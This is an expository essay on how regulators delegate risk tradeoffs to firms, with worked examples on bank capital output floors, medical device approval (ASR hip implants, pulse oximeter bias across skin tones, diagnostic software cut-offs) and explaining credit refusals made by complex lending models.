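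The output floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates the total with its own models, then again with the standard approach, and must use at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Suppose the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. At 8 percent, the models alone would require €4.8 billion of capital. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion and the requirement to €5.8 billion. A bank whose models give €80 billion is unaffected, even if its models are badly wrong.

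The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but it does not make the estimates more accurate. It also brings back some of the problems of flat charges. Once the floor applies, a new €10 million loan to a company without an external credit rating adds €580,000 to the requirement, however risky the company is. Under the formula above, the loan would need €489,000 at 0.38 percent and about €1.2 million at 5 percent. A bank bound by the floor would again need little capital relative to risk for its riskiest loans.

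The Committee also raised the lowest probability of default that a bank may report for a company, from 0.03 to 0.05 percent, and gave more detailed instructions for estimating. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 inspections and about 100 staff.

The floor already applies in the European Union, but its current level will affect few banks. It started at 50 percent in 2025, is 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. It would not affect the bank in the example, at €60 billion, this year. Until the end of 2032, EU lawmakers also let a bank calculating the floor give an unrated company a weight of 65 percent instead of 100, provided that the bank's own model puts the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5 percent. More than half of the approved loans in the German study had reported probabilities below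 that limit, so banks may use their models to weaken the floor that is meant to check them.

Britain has no output floor in 2026. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed its version of the Basel III package until 1 January 2027. The floor is due to reach its full level in 2030.

The United States has been stricter with models and may soon drop them for loans. Its largest banks already calculate their requirements with both their own models and the regulators' standard method, and have to meet the stricter result, which amounts to an output floor of 100 percent. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) and two other agencies proposed replacing the two calculations with one. The change would apply mainly to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. These banks could no longer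 use their own models for credit risk or for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failures, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). They could still use models for trading, with no output floor.

American regulators would thus remove banks' discretion over loans, where a supervisor may wait years for enough defaults to judge a model, but keep it for trading, where results arrive daily. The reasoning is sensible, though the study of trading reports suggests that daily results are not enough when a bank is short of capital. Jones Day, another law firm, warns that other countries may respond to the departures from the Basel standard by relaxing their own rules.

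The proposal set no date for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out in May 2026 in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. The Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

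## Hip implants, pulse oximeters and the manufacturer's judgment of acceptable risk

Bank regulators decided how safe banks should be and let the banks measure their own risk. Medical device makers both estimate the risks of their products and write the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

Under American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits to patients outweigh the remaining risks. Neither law sets a numerical limit on how often a hip implant may fail or how far a blood-oxygen reading may differ from the true value.

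### Who decides what is acceptable

Most makers fill this gap with ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management for medical devices that American and European regulators recognise. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A maker lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates the probability and severity of each, and compares the results with its own criteria. If a risk is too high, the maker redesigns the device, adds safeguards or warns users. After launch, the maker has to collect reports from ordinary use and revise its estimates.

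Clause 4.2 of the standard (reproduced in Outsourced Pharma, 2020) leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the manufacturer, whose "top management shall define and document a policy" for setting them. The policy must take account of regulations, other standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives examples of what companies write, including a policy that rules out any device that could cause a death. Such a policy might leave a company unable to sell some products. In a sample policy from Medical Device HQ, a training firm, the company marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk on a matrix of probability and severity, and bases it on the state of the art.

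Suppose two companies each estimate that a fault will force 5 patients in 1,000 to have a second operation, and both class that as a serious harm. If one company's policy accepts serious harms up to 1 in 100 and the other's only up to 1 in 1,000, the first can go ahead with its design while the second has to change it, even though both have followed the standard.

Manufacturers' discretion has limits. Johner Institute points out that regulation already requires them to minimise risks as far as possible, without regard to economic considerations. Reviewers can also challenge a manufacturer's file. In the United States the reviewers are FDA staff, and in Europe they are notified bodies, private certification companies that the manufacturer pays. But reviewers mostly work from the manufacturer's own estimates, and a hip implant design that lowers one risk often raises another, so nobody can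 reduce every risk at once.

### Clearance by similarity

Most devices of moderate risk reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, rather than prove independently that its own device is safe and effective. The new device must have the same purpose as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it perform worse. For blood-oxygen monitors, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommends a table comparing the new device with the predicate and an explanation of why each difference will not significantly affect safety.

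This is a relative outcome standard, which requires a device to be about as good as an older one. It is inexpensive to apply and suits products that improve in small steps. However, it leaves any tradeoff roughly where the older device set it, even if nobody ever examined that tradeoff. Small losses can also add up. If each generation could be half a percentage point worse than the last without a reviewer noticing, ten generations could lose five points. According to Infection Control Today, a maker may even cite as its comparison a device that another company has voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA did not order it off the market and no court found it misbranded.

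The highest-risk devices normally need premarket approval instead, which requires the maker to submit evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical studies.

### Metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip has a ball, which sits on a stem in the thigh bone, and a cup, which the surgeon fixes in the pelvis. For decades most hips had a metal ball turning against a plastic liner. The liner wears, and the body's reaction to the plastic particles can dissolve the surrounding bone until the implant comes loose. Engineers approximate the volume of worn material, *V*, as:

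*V* = *k* × *L* × *s*

*L* is the load, *s* is the distance the surfaces slide against each other, and *k* depends on the materials. With each step, a 50-millimetre ball slides about 1.8 times as far as a 28-millimetre one, so it wears the plastic faster. It also leaves less room in the pelvis for a thick liner. But a small ball has to move only a short way to come out of the cup, so it dislocates more easily. Surgeons who used plastic liners had to trade wear against dislocation.

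A metal cup seemed to remove the conflict because metal sliding on polished metal has a much lower *k*, and a metal cup can be thin enough to hold a ball nearly as large as a natural one. In laboratory machines that imitate walking, large metal balls did well because a film of fluid kept the surfaces apart. In patients, a cup at a steep angle could leave the ball pressing on the rim, which broke down the film. The joint then shed cobalt and chromium particles, which damaged muscle and bone in some patients.

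DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold its ASR hip as a total hip replacement and as a resurfacing version that capped the patient's own thigh bone. The cup was shallower than most, which allowed more movement but brought the rim closer to the load. The FDA cleared the total hip in 2005 based on its similarity to devices already on the market, without a clinical trial. The resurfacing version needed premarket approval in the United States and never received it, although DePuy sold it in other countries.

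Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the total hip's predicates, those devices' own predicates, and so on back, and counted 95 different devices. In a passage reproduced on the blog Shoulder Arthritis (2018), they wrote that many of the older devices behind 510(k) clearances had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. Surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the three researchers as saying that the outcome for the ASR was "a new device that was never shown to be safe and effective".

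The evidence that the hip was failing came from national joint registries, which record hip replacements and any later operations to replace the implant, called revisions. In a 2012 *Lancet* paper, Smith and colleagues analysed 402,051 hip replacements that the registry of England and Wales had recorded between 2003 and 2011, including 31,171 total hips with metal-on-metal bearings. The ASR figures in the table come from the same registry, and DePuy cited them when it recalled the device.

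| Implant | Patients | Revised within five years |
|---|---|---|
| ASR total hip | All | 13% |
| ASR resurfacing | All | 12% |
| Metal on metal, 46 mm ball | Younger women | 6.1% |
| Metal on plastic, 28 mm ball | Younger women | 1.6% |
| Metal on metal, 52 mm ball | Men aged 60 | 5.1% |
| Metal on metal, 28 mm ball | Men aged 60 | 3.2% |

Large metal balls failed sooner than small ones, although they were meant to be an improvement. In ceramic hips, larger balls did better. Among men aged 60, the five-year revision rate for ceramic balls in ceramic cups was 3.3 percent at 28 millimetres and 2.0 percent at 40. Ceramic bearings can crack or squeak, but on this evidence they came closer than metal to improving the tradeoff itself.

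Patients in registries are not randomly assigned an implant, and surgeons tended to choose metal-on-metal hips for younger, more active patients, who wear out any implant faster. The comparisons within one age group and sex remove much of this bias, and a 13 percent rate is hard to attribute to active patients. Surgeons may also have been quicker to replace metal hips after the publicity, which would inflate later figures, but the ASR rates came before the recall.

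DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem before sale, because the ASR's revision rate in the Australian registry stood out from that of other conventional hips after nine months. That depends on how long the trial ran. If 13 percent of ASR hips and 3 percent of others fail within five years, the expected result of a trial with 200 patients in each group is 26 revisions against 6, but only after the full five years. In the first year the difference might have been a few patients. Rita Redberg, the senior of the three researchers, called for randomised trials of all high-risk devices and noted in a UCSF release (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve one.

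The FDA tightened its rules for metal-on-metal hips after they had harmed patients. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the agency ordered manufacturers on 6 May 2011 to study how the hips were performing in patients. In February 2016 it ended clearance by similarity for metal-on-metal total hips and required premarket approval. Other implants can still use the similarity route. The FDA has been working on guidance about the evidence it expects for them and how to choose a predicate, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists both under the heading "under construction".

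The EU, which had moved hip replacements into its highest risk class in 2005, went further with its Medical Device Regulation. The regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires clinical investigations for most implants. A maker can rely on similarity to a competitor's device only if it has a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical file, and competitors seldom have a reason to sign one. Lawmakers later gave makers of older high-risk devices until the end of 2027 to comply.

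### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A patient whose hip implant fails eventually returns to a surgeon, who reports the failure, whereas a wrong pulse oximeter reading usually goes unnoticed.

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Healthy people are usually at 95 percent or more. The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red and more infrared, so the ratio of red to infrared absorption indicates the saturation. The device uses only the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse, which should cancel out the effect of skin, bone and anything else that stays constant. The maker calibrates the ratio against blood samples from volunteers.

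The effect of skin pigment does not cancel out completely in a pulse oximeter's reading. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that pigment makes red-light absorption respond less to changes in oxygen, so the device understates a fall in saturation.

The usual measure of accuracy is the accuracy root mean square, or *A*RMS. The tester subtracts the true saturation, from a blood sample, from the device's reading, squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the square root. If the readings are off by an average of *b* points, and scatter around that average with a spread of *s*, then:

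*A*RMS = √(*b*² + *s*²)

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended that finger-clip pulse oximeters have an overall error of 3 percentage points or less, based on at least 200 paired readings from at least 10 healthy volunteers. It said that at least two volunteers, or 15 percent of the group if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", but it set no separate accuracy limit for them.

A hypothetical example shows how little this could reveal. Suppose a device's readings have a spread of 2.5 points for everyone, are right on average for eight light-skinned volunteers, and are 3 points too high on average for two dark-skinned ones. The root-mean-square error for the whole group is √(2.5² + 0.2 × 3²), or about 2.8, which passes. For the two dark-skinned volunteers alone, it is √(2.5² + 3²), or about 3.9, which would fail.

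The guidance was only advice, and makers could propose another method. Ferryman and colleagues later checked how closely makers had followed the advice on skin tone. Sleep Review reported the results under a headline saying that few manufacturers test for skin-tone bias.

### What the readings missed

In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They used 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients on extra oxygen at their own hospital in the first half of that year, and 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted how often the blood sample showed an oxygen saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter showed an apparently reassuring 92 to 96 percent, and called this occult hypoxaemia.

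| True saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92–96% | Michigan hospital, 2020 | 178 hospitals, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) |
| White patients | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The Michigan gap hardly changed when the doctors adjusted for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation. But they used race as a stand-in for skin colour, and a patient's oxygen level can change within ten minutes. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices, adds that nearly all such research pooled oximeters from several makers and so cannot identify which models are at fault.

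Studies of other groups of patients found similar results. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covered 1,061 children and found occult hypoxaemia in 9.6 percent of readings from Black children and 5.8 percent from White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on general wards in American veterans' hospitals. In November 2026, Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* described a study of sleep clinics' methods, in which scoring by oximeter detected about 20 percent fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in White ones.

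There is less evidence on how much harm this does. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about patients' health. But it found fairly consistent signs that patients with occult hypoxaemia do worse, and some signs that Black patients with the condition may get poorer treatment than White patients.

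The most careful test of individual models, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, January 2026), studied five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. The researchers took 11,018 paired readings from 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units, drawing each blood sample straight after the oximeter reading. They also measured each patient's skin colour with a light meter.

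At the same true saturation, all five models gave higher readings for a typical dark-skinned patient than for a typical light-skinned one. The difference was only 0.6 to 1.5 points, but it greatly increased missed cases. The health service had told patients at home to seek help at 94 percent or below. Among patients whose true saturation was 92 percent or less, the share of readings above 94 ranged from 1.2 to 26.9 percent for light skin, depending on the model, and from 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin.

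A small average error matters so much because many patients are close to the threshold. If a patient's true saturation is 91 and the device's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the device will show more than 94 about 7 percent of the time when it has no average error, and about 23 percent of the time when it reads 1.5 points too high on average.

The oximeters also raised fewer false alarms for people with darker skin, and the five models differed greatly at every skin tone. Models that tended to read low missed few cases and raised many false alarms, while models that tended to read high did the reverse. Each maker in effect chose a balance between the two errors when it calibrated its device, and the accuracy standard left that choice open. *A*RMS showed no clear pattern by skin tone, because the scatter in the readings outweighed the small differences in average error.

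The study's patients were critically ill. Such patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which can worsen the bias, so the figures may not apply to people at home. Another limit is that only 16 percent of the blood samples had an oxygen saturation of 92 percent or below.

### The FDA's unfinished revision

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft replacement for its 2013 advice, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

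| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Paired readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Dark-skinned volunteers | 2, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| Overall *A*RMS, finger clip | 3% or less | Below 3%, with statistical confidence |
| Largest allowed gap in average error between skin tones | None stated | 1.5 points above 85% saturation, 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

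The limit on the gap between skin tones is the main change, because a good average across all patients can no longer make up for a large gap. Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit is too loose, because gaps of that size are at the upper end of what they measured and went with large differences in missed cases. They slightly overstate the problem, because the draft asks makers to show with 95 percent confidence that the gap is under the limit, so a device measured at 1.4 points would probably fail. But a device measured at 0.6 could pass, and even the smallest gaps in their data went with more missed cases.

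Other reviewers were mostly favourable. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the draft generally strengthens the standards. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned of unintended consequences unless the FDA refines it. They also noted that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years earlier.

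The FDA recommends that makers retest oximeters already on sale but would not require it. To encourage retesting, the agency intends to review the new data within 30 days if a device needs no substantial changes, and the maker could then label the device as accurate across skin tones and appear on a public list, as Undark (2025) reported. A maker that expects its device to fail has little reason to submit data.

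The FDA has not finalized its draft guidance on pulse oximeters, which it listed as "under construction" for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was among the agency's second-tier aims for fiscal 2027, which covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit. The 2013 guidance remains in effect until the draft is final.

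Some companies have already developed new devices. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor with a stated *A*RMS of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). Medtronic has obtained clearance for a new processor that it promotes as more consistent across skin tones. These may be real innovations, since an oximeter with less scatter and less bias misses fewer cases without raising more false alarms. But the evidence so far comes from the companies themselves, and one overall *A*RMS figure does not show the gap between groups. It is also unclear whether the draft, the bad publicity or ordinary competition prompted the work.

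### Cut-offs in diagnostic software

The health service chose the 94 percent threshold for Covid patients, but the maker often sets the threshold for software that uses AI to look for disease. Such a program typically scores how likely each scan is to show disease and flags every scan above the threshold. In an invented example, a program screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Cut-off | Sick people it flags | Healthy people it clears | Missed cases | False alarms | Flagged people who are sick |
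|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 5 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| High | 80% | 95% | 20 | 495 | 13.9% |

A better program would reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Without one, the maker can only trade one for the other, and its choice implies a view of how bad each is. If a missed case does *m* times as much harm as a false alarm, and the score is an accurate probability *p* of disease, then flagging a patient is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than 1 − *p*, which makes the best cut-off 1 / (1 + *m*). A maker that thinks a miss is 50 times as bad should flag anyone with a probability above about 2 percent, while one that thinks it is 10 times as bad should set the cut-off at about 9 percent. Medical studies can help estimate the harms, but how much weight to give a patient's anxiety and unnecessary biopsy is a value choice.

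The FDA sometimes narrows the manufacturer's choice. For IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease, the company consulted the agency and set minimum accuracy figures before its trial. The software had to flag at least 85 percent of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5 percent of those without it. In a trial that enrolled 900 patients, it flagged 87.2 percent and cleared 90.7 percent, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. A manufacturer that meets such minimums can still decide which kind of error to reduce.

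In other cases the FDA names the risks and leaves manufacturers to justify the tradeoff with their own evidence. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes a final order of 30 November 2026 on software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras, which covers risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The order puts the software in the FDA's middle risk class, so later products can normally be cleared by showing that they are similar to an existing one, and the first product's cut-off may become the benchmark for the rest.

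One cut-off can also produce different errors in different groups, as the 94 percent threshold did, and buyers can rarely check for this. In a 2025 review in *JAMA Network Open*, Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public records on 903 AI-enabled devices. The records described a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent) and stated that there had been none for 218. Of the 903 devices, only 145 (16 percent) had results by sex and 117 (13 percent) had results by age group. Companies may have given the FDA more detail than the public summaries contain, so these figures measure what doctors and patients can see.

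Even with complete figures, a manufacturer might be unable to equalise every kind of error between groups, because those goals can conflict mathematically, as they also do in hiring software. Publishing results by group would at least let a hospital see how the manufacturer had balanced the errors.

The FDA proposed in January 2025 that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance by group. It still did not finish that guidance in fiscal 2026, but Taylor reports that it is a top priority for fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the agency also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, before and after they go on sale (FDA 2026). A program that writes a free-text report on a scan may have no single cut-off to disclose, so it will be harder for a regulator to find out how the program balances missed disease against false alarms.

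## Explaining credit refusals made by complex models

Lending software also scores how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses people who score below a cut-off. American lenders must tell each refused applicant why, a duty that the makers of diagnostic software do not have.

### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and amended it two years later to give applicants a right to know why they were refused. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining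 how or why it counted against the applicant.

This outcome standard applies whatever model the lender uses. A traditional scorecard meets it easily, because it gives points for each factor and adds them up. Under the commentary, the lender can name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

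Even these two methods can produce different reasons, as some invented figures show.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 22 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 4 points short on income and 10 short on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 7 short on debt, so income is the main reason. The commentary allows either answer.

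A complex model does not assign points to each input that a lender could compare. It may pass 500 inputs through thousands of small decision trees, and the effect of one input then depends on the values of many others. Regulation B leaves lenders to decide how to draw reasons from such a model and how much accuracy to give up to make those reasons reliable.

### Guidance issued and withdrawn

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) that a lender cannot excuse itself by arguing that its own model is too complicated to understand.

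A further circular (Federal Register, 2024) concerned the bureau's sample refusal form, a checklist of common reasons. The bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item if it was not the real reason. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the customer's purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bureau was trying to prevent perfunctory compliance, since a lender can complete the form without understanding its model.

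The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. They were among 67 pieces of guidance that it withdrew together, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes its remark that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". The act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders still owe specific reasons. Neither circular had prescribed a method for finding those reasons, and the withdrawal did not settle which method lenders should use.

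Bank regulators have relaxed their guidance too. In April 2026 they replaced the advice they had given since 2011 on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty or misused models, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one check that may be more practical than a review of a model's theory. In its announcement of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

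In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use "super intelligence", its term for AI, in credit decisions and other business. The framework acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain, but it sets no new requirements and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely even when it is not binding.

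Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework ignores models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). Applicants already have a right to reasons under Regulation B, so the group's stronger point is that banks judge for themselves whether those reasons are any good.

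From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. This will help customers whose files contain mistakes, but a customer with an accurate file and 500 inputs will still not know which inputs mattered.

### Two ways of finding a reason

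Suppose a lender approves anyone who has an income of at least $40,000 or debts of at most 30 percent of income. An applicant who earns $38,000 and owes 50 percent of that fails both tests, so the lender refuses her.

One way to find the reason is to look for the smallest change that would have won approval. This is a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017. For an applicant *x* and a model *f*, the lender searches for the *x′* that minimises

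*d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) = approve

where *d* measures the distance between the real applicant and the imagined one. The applicant in the example needs another $2,000 of income, a rise of about 5 percent. To pass on debt she would have to bring it down from $19,000 to $11,400, a cut of 40 percent. The nearest change is to income, so the lender names income.

The other common method estimates how much each input contributed to the refusal. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide winnings among players who earned them jointly. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his formula to predictions in 2017, in a tool called SHAP. The lender starts with the approval rate for the whole population and reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how much each one changes the chance of approval. The size of each change can depend on the order, so the method averages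 over every order.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes either an income test or a debt test. Half of all applicants pass on income and 80 percent pass on debt, and the two results are independent. An applicant the lender knows nothing about has a 90 percent chance of approval, since only 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent fail both tests. If the lender first learns that she fails on income, her chance drops to 80 percent, the share of applicants who pass on debt. If it first learns that she fails on debt, her chance drops to 50 percent, the share who pass on income.

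| Order in which the facts come in | Change from learning her income | Change from learning her debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.9 to 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.8 to 0 = −0.8 |
| Debt, then income | 0.5 to 0 = −0.5 | 0.9 to 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The two values add up to −0.9, the whole fall from 90 percent to zero. Debt accounts for twice as much of the fall as income because fewer applicants fail on debt, so failing on it does more to set this applicant apart. The lender therefore gives debt as the reason for the refusal.

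Both calculations are correct. The counterfactual shows the applicant what she could do next, while the Shapley values show what distinguished her from other people. A notice under Regulation B should help her understand both, since Congress wanted applicants to learn how to improve their chances and also wanted to expose discrimination. If the model has two inputs, the lender can list both, but if it has 500, the lender has to choose which to list.

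Each method also involves a choice, which for Shapley values is the comparison group. If only 30 percent of applicants passed on debt, the same calculation would give −0.425 for income and −0.225 for debt, and the main reason would switch to income although neither the applicant nor the lender's rule had changed. The commentary's scorecard methods have the same ambiguity. For a model that just adds up points, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average, which is exactly what the commentary tells lenders to calculate.

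Counterfactuals depend on how the lender measures distance. A pensioner with a fixed income might find it easier to sell a car and pay off $7,600 than to earn another $2,000 a year. How hard each change would be depends on the applicant's circumstances, and the lender's software seldom has data on them.

The calculation gets harder as inputs multiply. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

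*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. For 500 inputs, the number of sets has about 150 digits. Software for decision trees has shortcuts, and other tools estimate the values from a sample.

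Credit data are also correlated, so the tool must either allow unrealistic combinations of inputs or exclude them. If it fixes an applicant's income and draws her debts at random from the population, it may test the model on someone who earns $20,000 and has a $900,000 mortgage. If it draws only realistic combinations, it can attribute part of the refusal to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that reported such an input as a reason for the refusal would violate Regulation B, because it had never considered that factor.

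### Explanation tools on credit data

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and Stanford researchers including Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested whether commercial tools can explain credit refusals made by complex models. They built lending models of varying complexity from credit records and applied tools from seven companies, along with free ones such as SHAP. One check was whether changing the inputs a tool had picked out for an applicant changed the model's prediction. Some tools reliably picked out inputs that did, others performed poorly, and no tool was best at every task. The results suggest that a lender can draw usable reasons from a complex model if it chooses its tool carefully and knows how to use it.

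Different tools often give conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they ran into such conflicts in their work. The researchers also compared six methods on several data sets, including German loan records, and found that the methods often picked different inputs as most important. In 2025, Luyun Lin and Yiqing Wang studied models of credit card default and found that SHAP's consistency depended on how important the input was. This matters for refusals because the fourth reason on a notice may be only slightly more important than the fifth.

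A lender that can choose how to explain its model can also choose among reasons, and might prefer the least embarrassing one. A dishonest lender could use a method that Dylan Slack and colleagues described in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) to build a model that discriminates against real applicants but looks harmless when examined with those two tools. Both tools work by running a model on large numbers of artificial applicants. The researchers trained a component to recognise the artificial applicants, and had the model score those on an innocent factor and real people on race or sex. Volkswagen's engine software similarly detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The paper demonstrates the method but is not evidence that any lender has used it.

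### Whether lenders need complex models

If explanations of complex models are unreliable, lenders could use models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched its model perfectly would be identical to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. She also called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records.

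Rudin's best evidence comes from lending. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, ran a competition to explain complex models, using about 10,000 applications for home equity credit with 23 inputs each. Her team submitted a model that people could follow from start to finish, and it was about as accurate as the best complex ones. If that held everywhere, lenders could meet their duty to give reasons with almost no loss of accuracy, and regulators would have no tradeoff to delegate.

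Simple models probably do not match complex ones on all credit data. FICO had already reduced each applicant's history to 23 informative numbers, which left little for a complex model to add. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) used more than 500 inputs for each of over 200,000 borrowers. In its data, a linear regression on a few variables predicted repayment considerably worse than a model made of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

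But a regression on a few variables is about the simplest model a lender could use. Models like Rudin's fall between it and the 500-input trees, as do models that use many inputs but let each one affect the score separately, so that a lender can read off its contribution as it would from a scorecard. Blattner and colleagues' comparison shows that extreme simplicity reduces accuracy, but not how much accuracy a well-designed interpretable model would lose on the same data. To find out, a lender has to test such a model on its own records.

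### Regulating a model through a partial view

Blattner and colleagues used their data to ask what a regulator should do if complex models predict better. In their theory, a lender builds the model and a regulator sets limits on it. The two have somewhat different goals; for instance, the lender may want profit while the regulator also cares about equal treatment. The regulator cannot understand the whole model and sees only a short description of it in terms of a few variables.

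The regulator can ban any model that is too complex to describe fully. It then sees the whole model and gets its way on every part of it, but must accept poor predictions. Or it can allow complex models and set conditions on the short description. The lender then follows the regulator's wishes in the part of the model that the description covers and its own in the rest.

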